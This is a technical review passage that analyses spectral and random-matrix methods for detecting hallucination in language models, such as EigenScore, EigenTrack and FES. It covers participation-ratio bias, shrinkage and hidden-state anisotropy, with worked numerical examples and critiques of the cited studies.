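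Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, explain why there is a threshold. Let T(z) be the average of x/(z − x) over all d noise eigenvalues x. A number z above the noise can be an eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix only if T(z) = 1/θ. T(z) increases as z falls towards the upper edge of the noise, but it gets no higher than 1/√γ because noise eigenvalues are sparse near the edge. If θ is less than √γ, then 1/θ exceeds that limit and the equation has no solution above the noise. The largest eigenvalue then stays at the edge, where it would be without the spike.

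The direction is harder to recover than the eigenvalue. A natural measure of success is the squared overlap, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and close to 0 for a random guess. Above the threshold, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give it as

(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ),

and below the threshold it is 0. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* cites an equivalent formula from Johnstone and Lu, and points out that the estimate converges to the true direction only if γ goes to zero. In other words, collecting more vectors is not enough unless their number grows faster than the number of dimensions.

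The next table follows one spike with θ = 10 in 4,096 dimensions.

| Tokens | Threshold √γ | Upper edge of the noise | Sample eigenvalue of the spike | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 3.2 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 0.68 |
| 4,096 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 0.90 |

At 100 tokens, the spike is above the threshold but hardly usable. Its eigenvalue is only 1.3 above the edge, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 if Baik and colleagues' formula for random variation applies to real data of this shape, so in many texts it would not stand out. The estimated direction is about 70 degrees from the true one. A spike with θ = 5 would be invisible at 100 tokens but visible at 400, so a longer text can appear to have more structure than a shorter one from the same source.

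These thresholds are small compared with the total variance, which is about 4,100 in this example. A spike with θ = 6.4 holds only about 0.16% of it, and any direction that matters much to the model could easily hold more. Estimating the direction takes a stronger spike. For the estimated and true directions to have a squared overlap of one half, the spike must hold about 1% of the total variance at 100 tokens and about 9% with ten answers, though the formula may not be reliable for so few vectors.

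### Why the participation ratio depends on the number of vectors

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k. Its dependence on sample size is easy to derive because both sums can be written in terms of inner products.

Take n independent vectors with mean zero and the same squared length L. The eigenvalues of their Gram matrix add up to nL. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of (hᵢ·hⱼ)² over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. The n self-pairs contribute L² each. The other n(n − 1) pairs contribute L²/PR_true each on average, where PR_true is the participation ratio of the true covariance. Dividing one sum by the square of the other gives

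1/PR_observed ≈ 1/n + (1 − 1/n)/PR_true ≈ 1/PR_true + 1/n.

If the true value is 50, the last formula gives 8.3 with 10 vectors, 33 with 100 and 48 with 1,000. If the true value is 500, it gives 9.8 with 10 vectors. The observed value can never exceed n, so ten answers are too few to show that a model's answers vary in 50 directions rather than 500.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general law that adds a 1/q term for experiments that record only q of a much larger number of neurons. They compare it to the formula for resistors in parallel, where the smallest resistance matters most. Researchers studying a language model can read every coordinate of its hidden states, so they don't need the 1/q term.

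Their law also covers vectors of different lengths if n is replaced by a smaller effective number, which is the square of the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the lengths. For example, if one token in a 100-token text has a squared length 100 times that of each of the others, the effective number is 3.9. The participation ratio of that text, computed without subtracting the average vector, cannot be higher than 3.9, whatever the directions of the vectors.

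### Correcting the participation ratio

The bias comes from pairing each vector with itself, so Chun and colleagues correct it by leaving those pairs out. In the simplest case, where the vectors have equal length and mean zero, their estimate is 1 divided by the average squared cosine similarity between different vectors. If that average is 0.02, the corrected estimate is 50 for any number of vectors, whereas the usual formula gives 8.5 for ten vectors.

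The full estimator also handles an unknown mean. Subtracting the sample average introduces a bias, because each vector is part of that average. Chun and colleagues avoid this by expanding the formula into products of up to four vectors and averaging only over cases where the vectors are all different. They treat the recorded coordinates the same way. This makes the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio unbiased, without assuming a particular distribution.

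They first tested the estimator on simulated data with a true dimensionality of 50. The estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of sample sizes and numbers of simulated neurons, apart from a small bias when either was very low. They then took random subsets of four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans. The true dimensionality was unknown, so they could check only whether small subsets gave the same estimate as the full data. The corrected estimate changed least with sample size in every case.

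In their most relevant test, they passed 483 sentences in each of nine languages through Llama 3 and kept the hidden state of the last token, which has 4,096 coordinates. With small samples, the usual formula gave values that were much too low, and correcting for the number of sentences removed most of the error. Correcting only for the number of coordinates made almost no difference, as expected when all of them are available. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula still showed values rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but it hid some finer detail.

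This is good evidence that the correction works for hidden states from separate sentences. It has several limits as a tool for measuring uncertainty:

- It needs at least four vectors, and a small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.
- It can be noisy. Ten vectors form 45 different pairs, and if their cosines behave like independent Gaussian numbers, the random error is about 20% of the estimate.
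- If all the answers are identical, the version that subtracts the mean gives 0/0.
- The vectors must be independent draws. Separately sampled answers to one prompt meet this condition, but the tokens of one text do not.

The correction also does little for detectors that always use the same number of answers, n. If the vectors have equal length and the mean is not subtracted, the usual participation ratio is n/(1 + (n − 1)m), where m is the average squared cosine between different vectors, and the corrected ratio is 1/m. When n is fixed, both ratios rank the questions identically, so they have the same AUROC. The correction matters when n varies, as it does for scores computed over tokens.

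EigenScore and effective rank have no equally simple correction. The participation ratio needs only the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares, which are both sums over pairs of vectors, while the logarithms in EigenScore and the entropy in effective rank depend on the whole spectrum. Chun and colleagues note that the same approach can estimate sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues, which would recover more of the spectrum.

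They also offer an extension for noisy measurements, which requires two recordings of the same inputs and multiplies values from one by values from the other so that independent noise averages out. In principle, a researcher could remove some of the wording noise by using two paraphrases of every answer as the two recordings, but only if the paraphrases varied independently of each other.

### Shrinkage

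Shrinkage is an older and more general remedy. It pulls the sample eigenvalues towards one another, because sampling noise makes the large ones too large and the small ones too small. According to *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector*, the idea dates back at least to Charles Stein's work in 1956, and Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf developed it in a series of papers from 2003 onwards. Their simplest method averages the sample covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity, using weights that minimize the expected squared error of the whole matrix. This resembles EigenScore's fixed α, except that the data determine the amount of shrinkage.

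Shrinkage could easily remove the signal a detector is meant to find. In the example with θ = 10 and 100 tokens, the best weight on the sample covariance matrix is about 0.0006. This reduces the spike's eigenvalue from 56 to 1.04, although its true value is 11. The spike is lost because the method minimizes error across the whole matrix, and almost all of that error comes from the other 4,095 directions.

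Other kinds of shrinkage adjust each eigenvalue separately, by an amount that depends on the purpose. Inverting the formula for λ estimates the spike's true variance, turning 56 into 11. The value that minimizes the matrix's squared error is 1 plus θ times the squared overlap, or about 2.2, which is low because the estimated direction is mostly wrong. None of these methods improves the direction. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* quotes Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, who say even an ideal method of this type is "doomed" to use the noisy sample eigenvectors. Better directions require outside information about the true ones.

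### Why tokens break the assumptions

The hidden states of a text's tokens are correlated, because attention builds each one partly from earlier tokens and neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same phrase and topic. Correlated tokens contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so the effective sample size is smaller than the token count.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the hidden states are still pure noise, but each token has correlation r with the one before it, r² with the one before that, and so on. The 1/n term in the participation ratio then becomes 1/n_eff, where n_eff is about n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²). For 100 tokens, n_eff is 60 when r = 0.5, 22 when r = 0.8 and about 10 when r = 0.9. The corrected estimator does not fix this, because it leaves out each token's pairing with itself but keeps its pairings with highly correlated nearby tokens,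 which cause the same kind of bias.

Correlation also widens the spectrum. For 100 independent tokens, the eigenvalues of HHᵀ/d lie between 0.71 and 1.34. With r = 0.8, they range from roughly 0.1 to 9, and about a sixth of them are above 1.34. Comparing this text with the Marchenko–Pastur law would therefore show more than a dozen apparent spikes, although the only structure in the data is that each token resembles the one before it.

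The law also assumes that the true covariance is isotropic, meaning that every direction has the same variance. If it is not, the noise band has different edges. Baik and Silverstein use an equation that gives them for any set of true eigenvalues. In the notation used here, it is

z(m) = −1/m + γ · average of t/(1 + tm),

where the average is over the true eigenvalues t. The edges are the values of z at the points where its slope is zero. When every t is 1, those points are m = −1/(1 ± √γ), and z takes the familiar values (1 ± √γ)². The difficulty in practice is that the equation requires the true eigenvalues, which are what the researcher is trying to learn about.

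For example, suppose the total variance is still 4,096 but is spread evenly over only 500 of the 4,096 directions. At 100 tokens, the covariance eigenvalues of pure noise would range from 12.5 to 86 instead of from 29 to 55. An eigenvalue of 80 would look like a strong spike under the usual law, even though all 500 directions have the same variance.

The hidden states of almost any real text will therefore depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Ettori (2026) uses the distance from this law as an input to EigenTrack, a hallucination detector, and acknowledges in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* that deep networks rarely behave like pure noise. A baseline made by permuting the actual hidden states can at least keep the unequal variances of their coordinates.

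Unequal variances also make the Hidden Score depend more on text length. Between 100 and 400 tokens, the score falls by 0.04 when isotropic noise fills all 4,096 dimensions, but by 0.49 when the noise fills only 500, because 400 tokens span most of the available directions. Beyond 500 tokens, the score would be minus infinity. Real hidden states probably have a little variance in every direction, which would keep the score finite, but it would still fall as the text got longer.

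## Does closeness to the noise spectrum reveal hallucination?

Real hidden states almost never follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, but their distance from it could still depend on how reliable the text is. Two recent detectors use random matrix theory in this way, but they link resemblance to noise with opposite outcomes. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states drift towards the noise spectrum when a model hallucinates. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) reports that attention resembles a random matrix when the model is right. The two claims concern different matrices and different properties of the eigenvalues, so both could be true, but neither has strong support yet.

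### How EigenTrack works

At each generated token, EigenTrack joins the hidden states from several layers into one vector, then stacks the vectors of the N most recent tokens into a matrix. The eigenvalues are the squared singular values of this matrix divided by N.

Each window yields 22 features, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between neighbouring ones, the entropy and variance of the spectrum, and two measures of its distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. The first measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the spectrum's density with the law's. The second, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the eigenvalues would have to move to match the law.

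A small recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, turns these features into a probability of hallucination. Unlike EigenScore, it must be trained on labelled answers. Ettori and colleagues tried three types, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns what to keep in memory, performed best. The table gives the GRU's AUROCs with all 22 features and with the best and worst three-feature sets.

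| Model | All 22 features | Best three | Worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-1B | 0.842 | 0.774 | 0.644 |
| LLaMa-3B | 0.861 | 0.779 | 0.662 |
| LLaMa-7B | 0.894 | 0.789 | 0.698 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.824 | 0.780 | 0.649 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.931 | 0.813 | 0.726 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.687 |
| LLaVa-7B (text and images) | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.740 |

On LLaMa-7B, EigenScore reached 0.810 and a classifier trained on eigenvalues from attention maps reached 0.871. EigenScore uses no labels, so the gap between it and EigenTrack may come from training rather than better features.

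Ettori and colleagues say that the best sets of three features tended to include the KL divergence, the leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them. But they give no AUROC for the distance from the noise law alone, or for the other features without it, so the high AUROCs don't show that closeness to noise is what matters.

The noise law may contribute little. For a given model and a full window, the reference curve is always the same, so both distances are just further summaries of the same eigenvalues. Suppose the window holds 50 tokens from one layer with 4,096 dimensions, all vectors have the same length, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3. After division by the number of dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is 15.7 and the other 49 are 0.7, while noise would give values between 0.79 and 1.23. The Wasserstein distance is about 0.58, and it rises to about 1.17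 if the cosine similarity is 0.6. In this simple case, being closer to noise only means that the tokens are less alike, which could also happen when a text changes subject.

The KL divergence also becomes infinite when any part of the observed spectrum lies outside the noise band, where the noise density is zero. This nearly always happens, so any working program has to smooth the density or add a small constant, and the result then depends on that choice.

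### Does layer normalisation make hidden states look like noise?

Ettori and colleagues defend the Marchenko–Pastur baseline by arguing that activations have a mean near zero and only weak correlations between dimensions. They say that layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector inside the model, centres the activations and fixes their variance, and that weight decay and Adam-style optimisation, two standard parts of training, make directions nearly orthogonal. In a master's thesis, Ettori goes further and models the activations as samples from an approximately isotropic Gaussian.

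The argument fails because layer normalisation works on one token at a time. It subtracts the average of that token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. This fixes the length of each vector but puts almost no limit on the angles between vectors, and those angles determine the spectrum. Fifty identical vectors can all be normalised, and their Gram matrix still has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models also use a variant, RMSNorm, that doesn't subtract the average.

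Orthogonal weights wouldn't help either, because rotating every hidden state in the same way leaves the spectrum unchanged. Ettori and colleagues cite *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* for this part of the argument, but a low-rank matrix is far from orthogonal.

Concatenating the hidden states of several layers adds more correlation, because each layer only updates the hidden state it receives. The combined vector then has fewer independent dimensions than entries, so the aspect ratio used in the noise law is too high.

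Ettori and colleagues also make a slip in the threshold for a visible spike. They define θ as the variance that a spike adds to noise of variance σ², and say that the spike becomes visible when θ exceeds σ²(1 + √γ). The standard condition is θ > σ²√γ; σ²(1 + √γ) is the threshold for the total variance, σ² + θ. The derivation in Ettori's thesis explains the slip, because θ there stands for the total. For 50 tokens in 4,096 dimensions and σ² = 1, the correct threshold for θ is 9.1 and the stated one is 10.1.

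That difference is small, but they also describe their condition as equivalent to the true variance exceeding the upper edge of the noise, which is 101 in this example. This would require θ to be about 100, eleven times the correct value. The sample eigenvalue, not the true variance, has to exceed the edge. The error probably did not affect the AUROCs, since none of the features described uses the threshold, but it would lead a reader to dismiss many real directions as noise.

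### Which way do hallucinated spectra move?

The hypothesis predicts that hallucinated text has fewer strong directions. In an example from LLaMa-3B, tracked over 80 generated tokens, hallucinated sequences had higher entropy and a lower KL divergence from the noise law, as expected. But they also had larger leading eigenvalues, which Ettori and colleagues interpret as variance concentrating in a few directions. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the higher entropy and the closer match to the noise law.

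A difference in scale could explain both. The feature adds up the five largest eigenvalues without dividing by the total, so it rises if the activations get larger. The median eigenvalue was higher for hallucinated sequences too, which fits this explanation. Dividing every eigenvalue by the total variance would test it.

Ettori's thesis has the same ambiguity. It describes hallucination as a collapse towards isotropic noise, but on the next page it describes hallucination as the appearance of correlated, low-rank perturbations, which would move the spectrum away from noise. The theory is hard to test because it allows the spectrum to move in either direction.

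### What the labels measure

The larger problem is how Ettori and colleagues obtained their examples of hallucination. For each passage they took from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, they asked the model the passage's own question and an unrelated question written by another model, LLaMa-8B. They labelled answers to the passage's own question as factual and answers to the unrelated question as hallucinated, with LLaMa-8B also judging the answers' consistency.

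The two classes therefore differ in their prompts. A classifier could get a high AUROC by recognising that the question doesn't fit the passage, or that a language model wrote the question, without detecting whether the answer is true. An answer to an unrelated question may also be correct, if the model learned the fact in training, or it may be an accurate statement that the passage doesn't help.

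Ettori and colleagues found that AUROC started near chance and rose sharply within the first few generated tokens, which they see as a sign that hallucination can be detected early. A mismatched prompt would produce the same curve, because attention brings the prompt into the hidden state of the first generated token, but the classifier has little of a spectrum to use until a few tokens have been generated.

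The second task, detecting unfamiliar inputs, has a similar weakness. It compares general questions with questions about European law, so a detector of topic or style would score well. On LLaMa-7B, EigenTrack scored 0.924 and a simple cosine distance scored 0.920.

### A re-test on small models

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) compares spectral detectors, including a version of EigenTrack, on HaluEval, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MedHallu (medical questions). The table gives length-controlled AUROCs, which compare answers of similar length.

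| Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| BERT | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

These results are far below the original ones, but the two tests differ in almost every respect:

- Dahlem and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a linear classifier.
- Their models have a few hundred million parameters at most, compared with 1 to 7 billion.
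- The models wrote nothing. They processed right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmarks.
- The answers were short, with a median of 7 tokens on HaluEval, 10 on TruthfulQA and 31 on MedHallu. Ettori and colleagues let models write up to 128 tokens and recommend windows of 25 to 50.
- The original AUROCs do not control for length. On HaluEval, length alone gave Dahlem and colleagues an AUROC of 0.96.

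The reported figures are also slightly inflated, because Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide whether a high or a low score indicates hallucination. A value of 0.52 is therefore hardly distinguishable from guessing.

In some cells, the port may have failed rather than the idea. For GPT-2 on TruthfulQA, and for Flan-T5 on HaluEval and MedHallu, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.50. Random scores would give an interval with some width, so the classifier almost certainly gave every answer the same score. LLM-Check's hidden-state features scored 0.59 to 0.72 in the same test and beat the port in all twelve cells, so the small models' hidden states contained some usable information.

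Dahlem and colleagues suggest that EigenTrack overfits to particular datasets, but they say short answers could also explain the result. Their re-test gives reason to doubt how far EigenTrack generalises, but it is not a failed replication. A fair replication would run the original GRU on a 7-billion-parameter model, with right and wrong answers to the same questions.

### Random-matrix spacing in attention

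Khazem's detector, Free-Energy Signatures (FES), uses attention instead of hidden states. An attention matrix records how much weight each token gives to itself and to every earlier token. At each layer, Khazem averages this matrix over the attention heads and makes it symmetric. The resulting matrix, A, describes a network whose points are tokens and whose links are attention weights. The graph Laplacian of this network is L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of A's row sums. The eigenvalues of L describe how well connected the network is.

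FES summarises these eigenvalues with formulas from physics. The partition function, Z(β) = Σ exp(−βλᵢ), depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalues when β is large and on all of them when β is small. Khazem uses it to compute the free energy, entropy and heat capacity at 20 values of β. The spectral form factor, |Σ exp(−itλᵢ)|²/n² for n tokens, is sensitive to how the eigenvalues are spaced, and Khazem computes it at 30 values of t. This gives 90 numbers per layer, and a logistic regression uses the numbers from every layer.

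The full set of features gave a mean AUROC of 0.763 over six models and six sets of questions, compared with 0.739 for a method based on four spectral summaries and 0.698 for the ten largest eigenvalues. This lead is uncertain because an appendix gives 0.798 for the same features, a discrepancy larger than the lead over the second-best method. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a classifier trained on Llama-3-8B averaged 0.840 when applied to five other models, while classifiers trained on each model's own answers averaged 0.683. It is hard to see why transfer would improve the result so much.

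The finding relevant to noise concerns the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. The ratio of two adjacent gaps is the smaller divided by the larger. For eigenvalues at 1, 2 and 2.5, the gaps are 1 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5. In a large symmetric matrix of random Gaussian numbers (the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, or GOE), eigenvalues repel each other, so very small gaps are rare and the average ratio is about 0.536. When eigenvalues are placed independently (Poisson statistics), they often fall close together and the average ratio is about 0.386.

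On HaluEval, Khazem measured average ratios of 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03 across the six models. Both averages are close to their theoretical values. The ratio is less informative for a single short text. With Poisson statistics, one ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the average over a 20-token matrix has an error of roughly 0.07, while the two groups differ by 0.11. Averaging over layers would help, but Khazem warns that the statistic is noisy for responses shorter than about 16 tokens.

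Khazem interprets GOE spacing as a sign that information flows through the whole text, and Poisson spacing as a sign that attention is confined to small, weakly connected groups of tokens. The mathematics supports the link with connectivity, because eigenvalues from separate blocks of a matrix don't repel each other. A matrix that nearly splits into blocks therefore has a lower ratio, even if each block on its own has GOE spacing.

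The link with correctness is less certain. A related score measures how far the spectral form factor is from that of a GOE matrix. Its direction reversed on the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, where correct reasoning was further from the GOE. (One passage of Khazem's paper gives the opposite direction for mathematics, but the results and discussion both give the direction reported here.) Achieving the score's mean AUROC of 0.71 requires a little labelled data for each task to determine which direction indicates an error.

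Dahlem and colleagues found another reversal with conductance, which is lower when a network splits more easily into two parts. In Pythia-160M, hallucinated answers had much lower conductance than factual ones on HaluEval, but slightly higher conductance on MedHallu.

### Can both claims hold?

EigenTrack associates resemblance to a random matrix with hallucination, while FES associates it with correct answers on most question sets. These findings don't contradict each other, because they rely on different measures of resemblance. EigenTrack uses the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the overall distribution of eigenvalues, and FES uses the gap ratio, which describes how neighbouring eigenvalues are spaced.

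A spectrum's closeness to the Marchenko–Pastur law and the repulsion between its eigenvalues can vary separately. The covariance matrix of pure noise has both properties: its spectrum follows the law, and its eigenvalues have an average spacing ratio of about 0.53, known as GOE spacing. Adding a few strong spikes moves the spectrum away from the law but hardly changes the ratio. Numbers drawn independently from the Marchenko–Pastur density match the law but have a ratio of 0.386. Since pure noise has GOE spacing, finding it in a matrix is not evidence that the matrix contains information.

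One mechanism could produce both results. When tokens attend widely to the same context, the attention network is well connected, which favours GOE spacing. Their hidden states also draw on the same earlier information, which makes them more alike and moves their spectrum away from noise. Both effects weaken when an answer makes little use of the context. This explanation is speculative, but it would fit EigenTrack's labels well, because a passage is of little use in answering an unrelated question. Both methods would then measure how much an answer draws on its context, which only sometimes indicates whether the answer is true.

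An experiment could separate these possibilities by comparing correct and incorrect answers, both for questions that fit the passage and for questions that don't. For each answer, the researcher would compute the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law and the gap ratio on both the hidden-state matrix and the attention Laplacian, holding the number of tokens fixed and dividing the eigenvalues by their total. If both claims hold, wrong answers to fitting questions should have hidden states closer to noise and attention with a lower gap ratio than right answers to the same questions. If the scores change only when the question doesn't fit the passage, they measure use of context rather than hallucination.

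## What happens when all hidden states point the same way?

The hidden states of unrelated texts often have high cosine similarity because they share one or a few dominant directions. This property, called anisotropy, changes the eigenvalues much as agreement between answers does, so a score can indicate confidence even when the answers disagree. Subtracting the shared part is easy, but it can also remove some of the signal, and some scores then no longer distinguish near-identical answers from unrelated ones.

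### From word vectors to massive activations

Researchers first saw the pattern in static word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) subtracted the average vector from every vector, then removed a few of the directions with the most variance. The processed vectors did consistently better on tests such as judging how similar two words or sentences are. *Simple and Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings* (2017) reports that the average vector was large and that most of what remained after subtracting it lay in about eight dimensions. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that the high-variance directions were also removed because they seemed to encode how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning.

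*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that word vectors in the early language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone, even though a word's vector differs in each context.

A handful of coordinates can create such a cone. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel drew attention to these outlier dimensions in 2021, noting that they can hide the structure in all the others. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found large values in the same two coordinates of almost all BERT vectors. Even one coordinate can be enough. Suppose that hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, one of which equals 192 for every token, while the others are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The cosine similarity of two unrelated tokens is then about 192²/(192² + 4,095), or 0.9, whereas without the outlier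 it would be about 0.

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described a related but separate phenomenon called massive activations. These are coordinates a thousand to a million times larger than usual, and they appear on only a few tokens, typically the first in the text. They make the hidden states of those tokens much longer than the rest, unlike an outlier dimension, which makes nearly all hidden states look alike.

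### Why does it happen?

Jun Gao and colleagues proposed an early explanation in 2019, based on rare tokens. Each training step pushes the vector of every token that did not come next away from the current hidden state. A rare token almost never comes next, so training keeps pushing its vector in much the same direction. Daniel Biś and colleagues argued in 2021 that this makes all the vectors drift together, and found that subtracting the average vector from each one leaves them almost isotropic.

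Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubt that rare tokens fully explain anisotropy. They tested models that read characters or bytes, which should be much less affected by rare tokens, and found substantial anisotropy in at least one layer of each. The speech models they tested had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer, but most convolutional image networks were close to isotropic.

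Godey and colleagues connect anisotropy with attention, which compares a "query" vector from each token with "key" vectors from the tokens it can attend to. During a BERT model's training, its average query and average key came to point in similar or opposite directions, while attention became concentrated on fewer tokens. They suggest that the aligned averages make this concentration easier by producing larger inner products. This can't be the full mechanism, because adding the same vector to every key adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the attention weights that the softmax function computes from those scores. A large average query could still sharpen attention by magnifying the differences between keys. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

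More recently, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that training updates mostly strengthen the few directions along which representations already vary, and that this process reinforces itself. In ten models, they found the main directions of variation in early activations and measured how much of the gradient (the signal that drives each update) lay along them. Early in training, these directions often had at least ten times as much gradient energy per dimension as directions perpendicular to them. This ratio was usually lower late in training. In the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6.

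This is weaker support than it appears. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of products of its input activations and error signals, so it will usually be larger along directions where the activations vary more, whatever causes the anisotropy. Bernas and colleagues also chose the directions using early activations, which favours a stronger result early in training. The three accounts are compatible, and none of the experiments shows how much each cause contributes.

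### How strong is it in recent models?

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states from 21 models, at the layer where each model's languages overlapped most. The average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

Models with the same average can have very different spectra. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both averaged 0.99, but after subtracting the mean, 98% of the variance lay in 2 directions for Qwen3-8B and 3,477 for OPT-6.7B. Subtracting the mean would therefore remove most of the problem in OPT-6.7B but not in Qwen3-8B.

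EigenScore uses the hidden state of each answer's last token, and these vectors may be much less alike. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 for a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.2 would have little effect, because ten unrelated answers would still have an effective rank of 9.8.

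The most extreme case comes from Mamba, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), the final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so their effective rank can be at most about 1.2. Averaging the same model's outputs over tokens instead gave an average cosine similarity of 0.453.

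*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model in a set of six, leaving out the smallest. The figure compares the length of the average input embedding (the vector that represents a token before the first layer), which is 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. But the average cosine between embeddings is only 0.05 in GPT-OSS-120B, lower than the 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-OSS-120B's average embedding is probably longer because its individual embeddings are much longer, roughly 100 compared with 1 if lengths are similar within each model. The comparison therefore mostly reflects embedding length, and it does not cover hidden states.

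### Ten answers with equal cosines

If ten vectors have length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity c, their Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and c everywhere else. Multiplying this matrix by a column of ones gives (1 + 9c) times that column, and multiplying it by any column whose entries add up to zero gives (1 − c) times that column. One eigenvalue is therefore 1 + 9c, and the other nine are 1 − c.

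Effective rank uses the square roots of these eigenvalues. At c = 0.9, the largest square root is 51% of their total, which gives the effective rank of 5.8 seen earlier for ten wordings of one answer. At c = 0.99, the largest is 78% of the total and the effective rank is 2.8. Neither value is a count of meanings, because in both cases every answer is equally far from all the others, so the answers form no clusters. Both effective rank and EigenScore fall steadily as c rises from 0, so in this example they add no information beyond the average cosine.

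Ten unrelated answers can also have the same Gram matrix as ten paraphrases. Suppose that 90% of every vector's squared length lies along a direction shared by all texts, and that the remaining 10% is unrelated from one answer to the next. Every pair of answers then has a cosine of 0.9. Ten paraphrases with pairwise cosines of 0.9 in a model with no shared direction would give the same matrix, so any score computed from the eigenvalues alone would be the same in both cases.

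The table shows the effect of centring, which means subtracting the average of the ten answers from each one. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. After centring, it equals the sum of the answers' squared distances from their average. EigenScore uses α = 0.001 and natural logarithms.

| Ten answers | Average cosine | EigenScore | Effective rank | Trace after centring | Effective rank after centring |
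|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs at 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| All pairs at 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.37 | 9.1 | 5 | 9 |
| All pairs at 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.84 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 9 |
| All pairs at 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.83 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Two unrelated answers, five times each | 0.44 | −5.20 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| The same, with 90% of squared length shared | 0.94 | −5.37 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

Centring removes the large eigenvalue and leaves nine equal ones, so the effective rank is 9 for every value of c below 1. Ten almost identical answers then get the same score as ten unrelated ones, and they score much higher than an even split between two unrelated answers. This happens because effective rank divides each eigenvalue by their total, which discards the size of the spread.

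Size and shape therefore need separate numbers. The first four rows have the same shape but very different traces, and the fifth has the same trace as the second but a different shape. For ten vectors of length 1, the trace after centring is 9(1 − m), where m is the average cosine over all pairs, so any information in the spectrum beyond m must come from its shape.

EigenScore does not divide the eigenvalues by their total, so it still reflects their size after centring. It is −2.75 when every pair of hidden states has a cosine similarity of 0.9, and −4.75 when every pair is at 0.99. But it combines size and shape in one number, so you cannot tell from a change in the score which of them changed.

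The trace also has to be judged against the model's own scale. In the last two rows, the shared direction reduces the trace from 5 to 0.5, although the answers disagree just as much. Ten unrelated answers would have a trace of 9 in the model without the shared direction and 0.9 in the model with it, so the even split's trace is 56% of the trace for unrelated answers in both models.

Vector length may carry its own signal. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tests a score based on how far hidden states move between tokens and layers within a single answer. Replacing distance with cosine similarity made the score much worse at predicting correctness in Qwen3 reasoning models, and one cosine version often fell below chance. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the cosine versions could match or beat the original. These results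 are a reason to record vector lengths before normalizing them, although the experiment did not measure spread across sampled answers.

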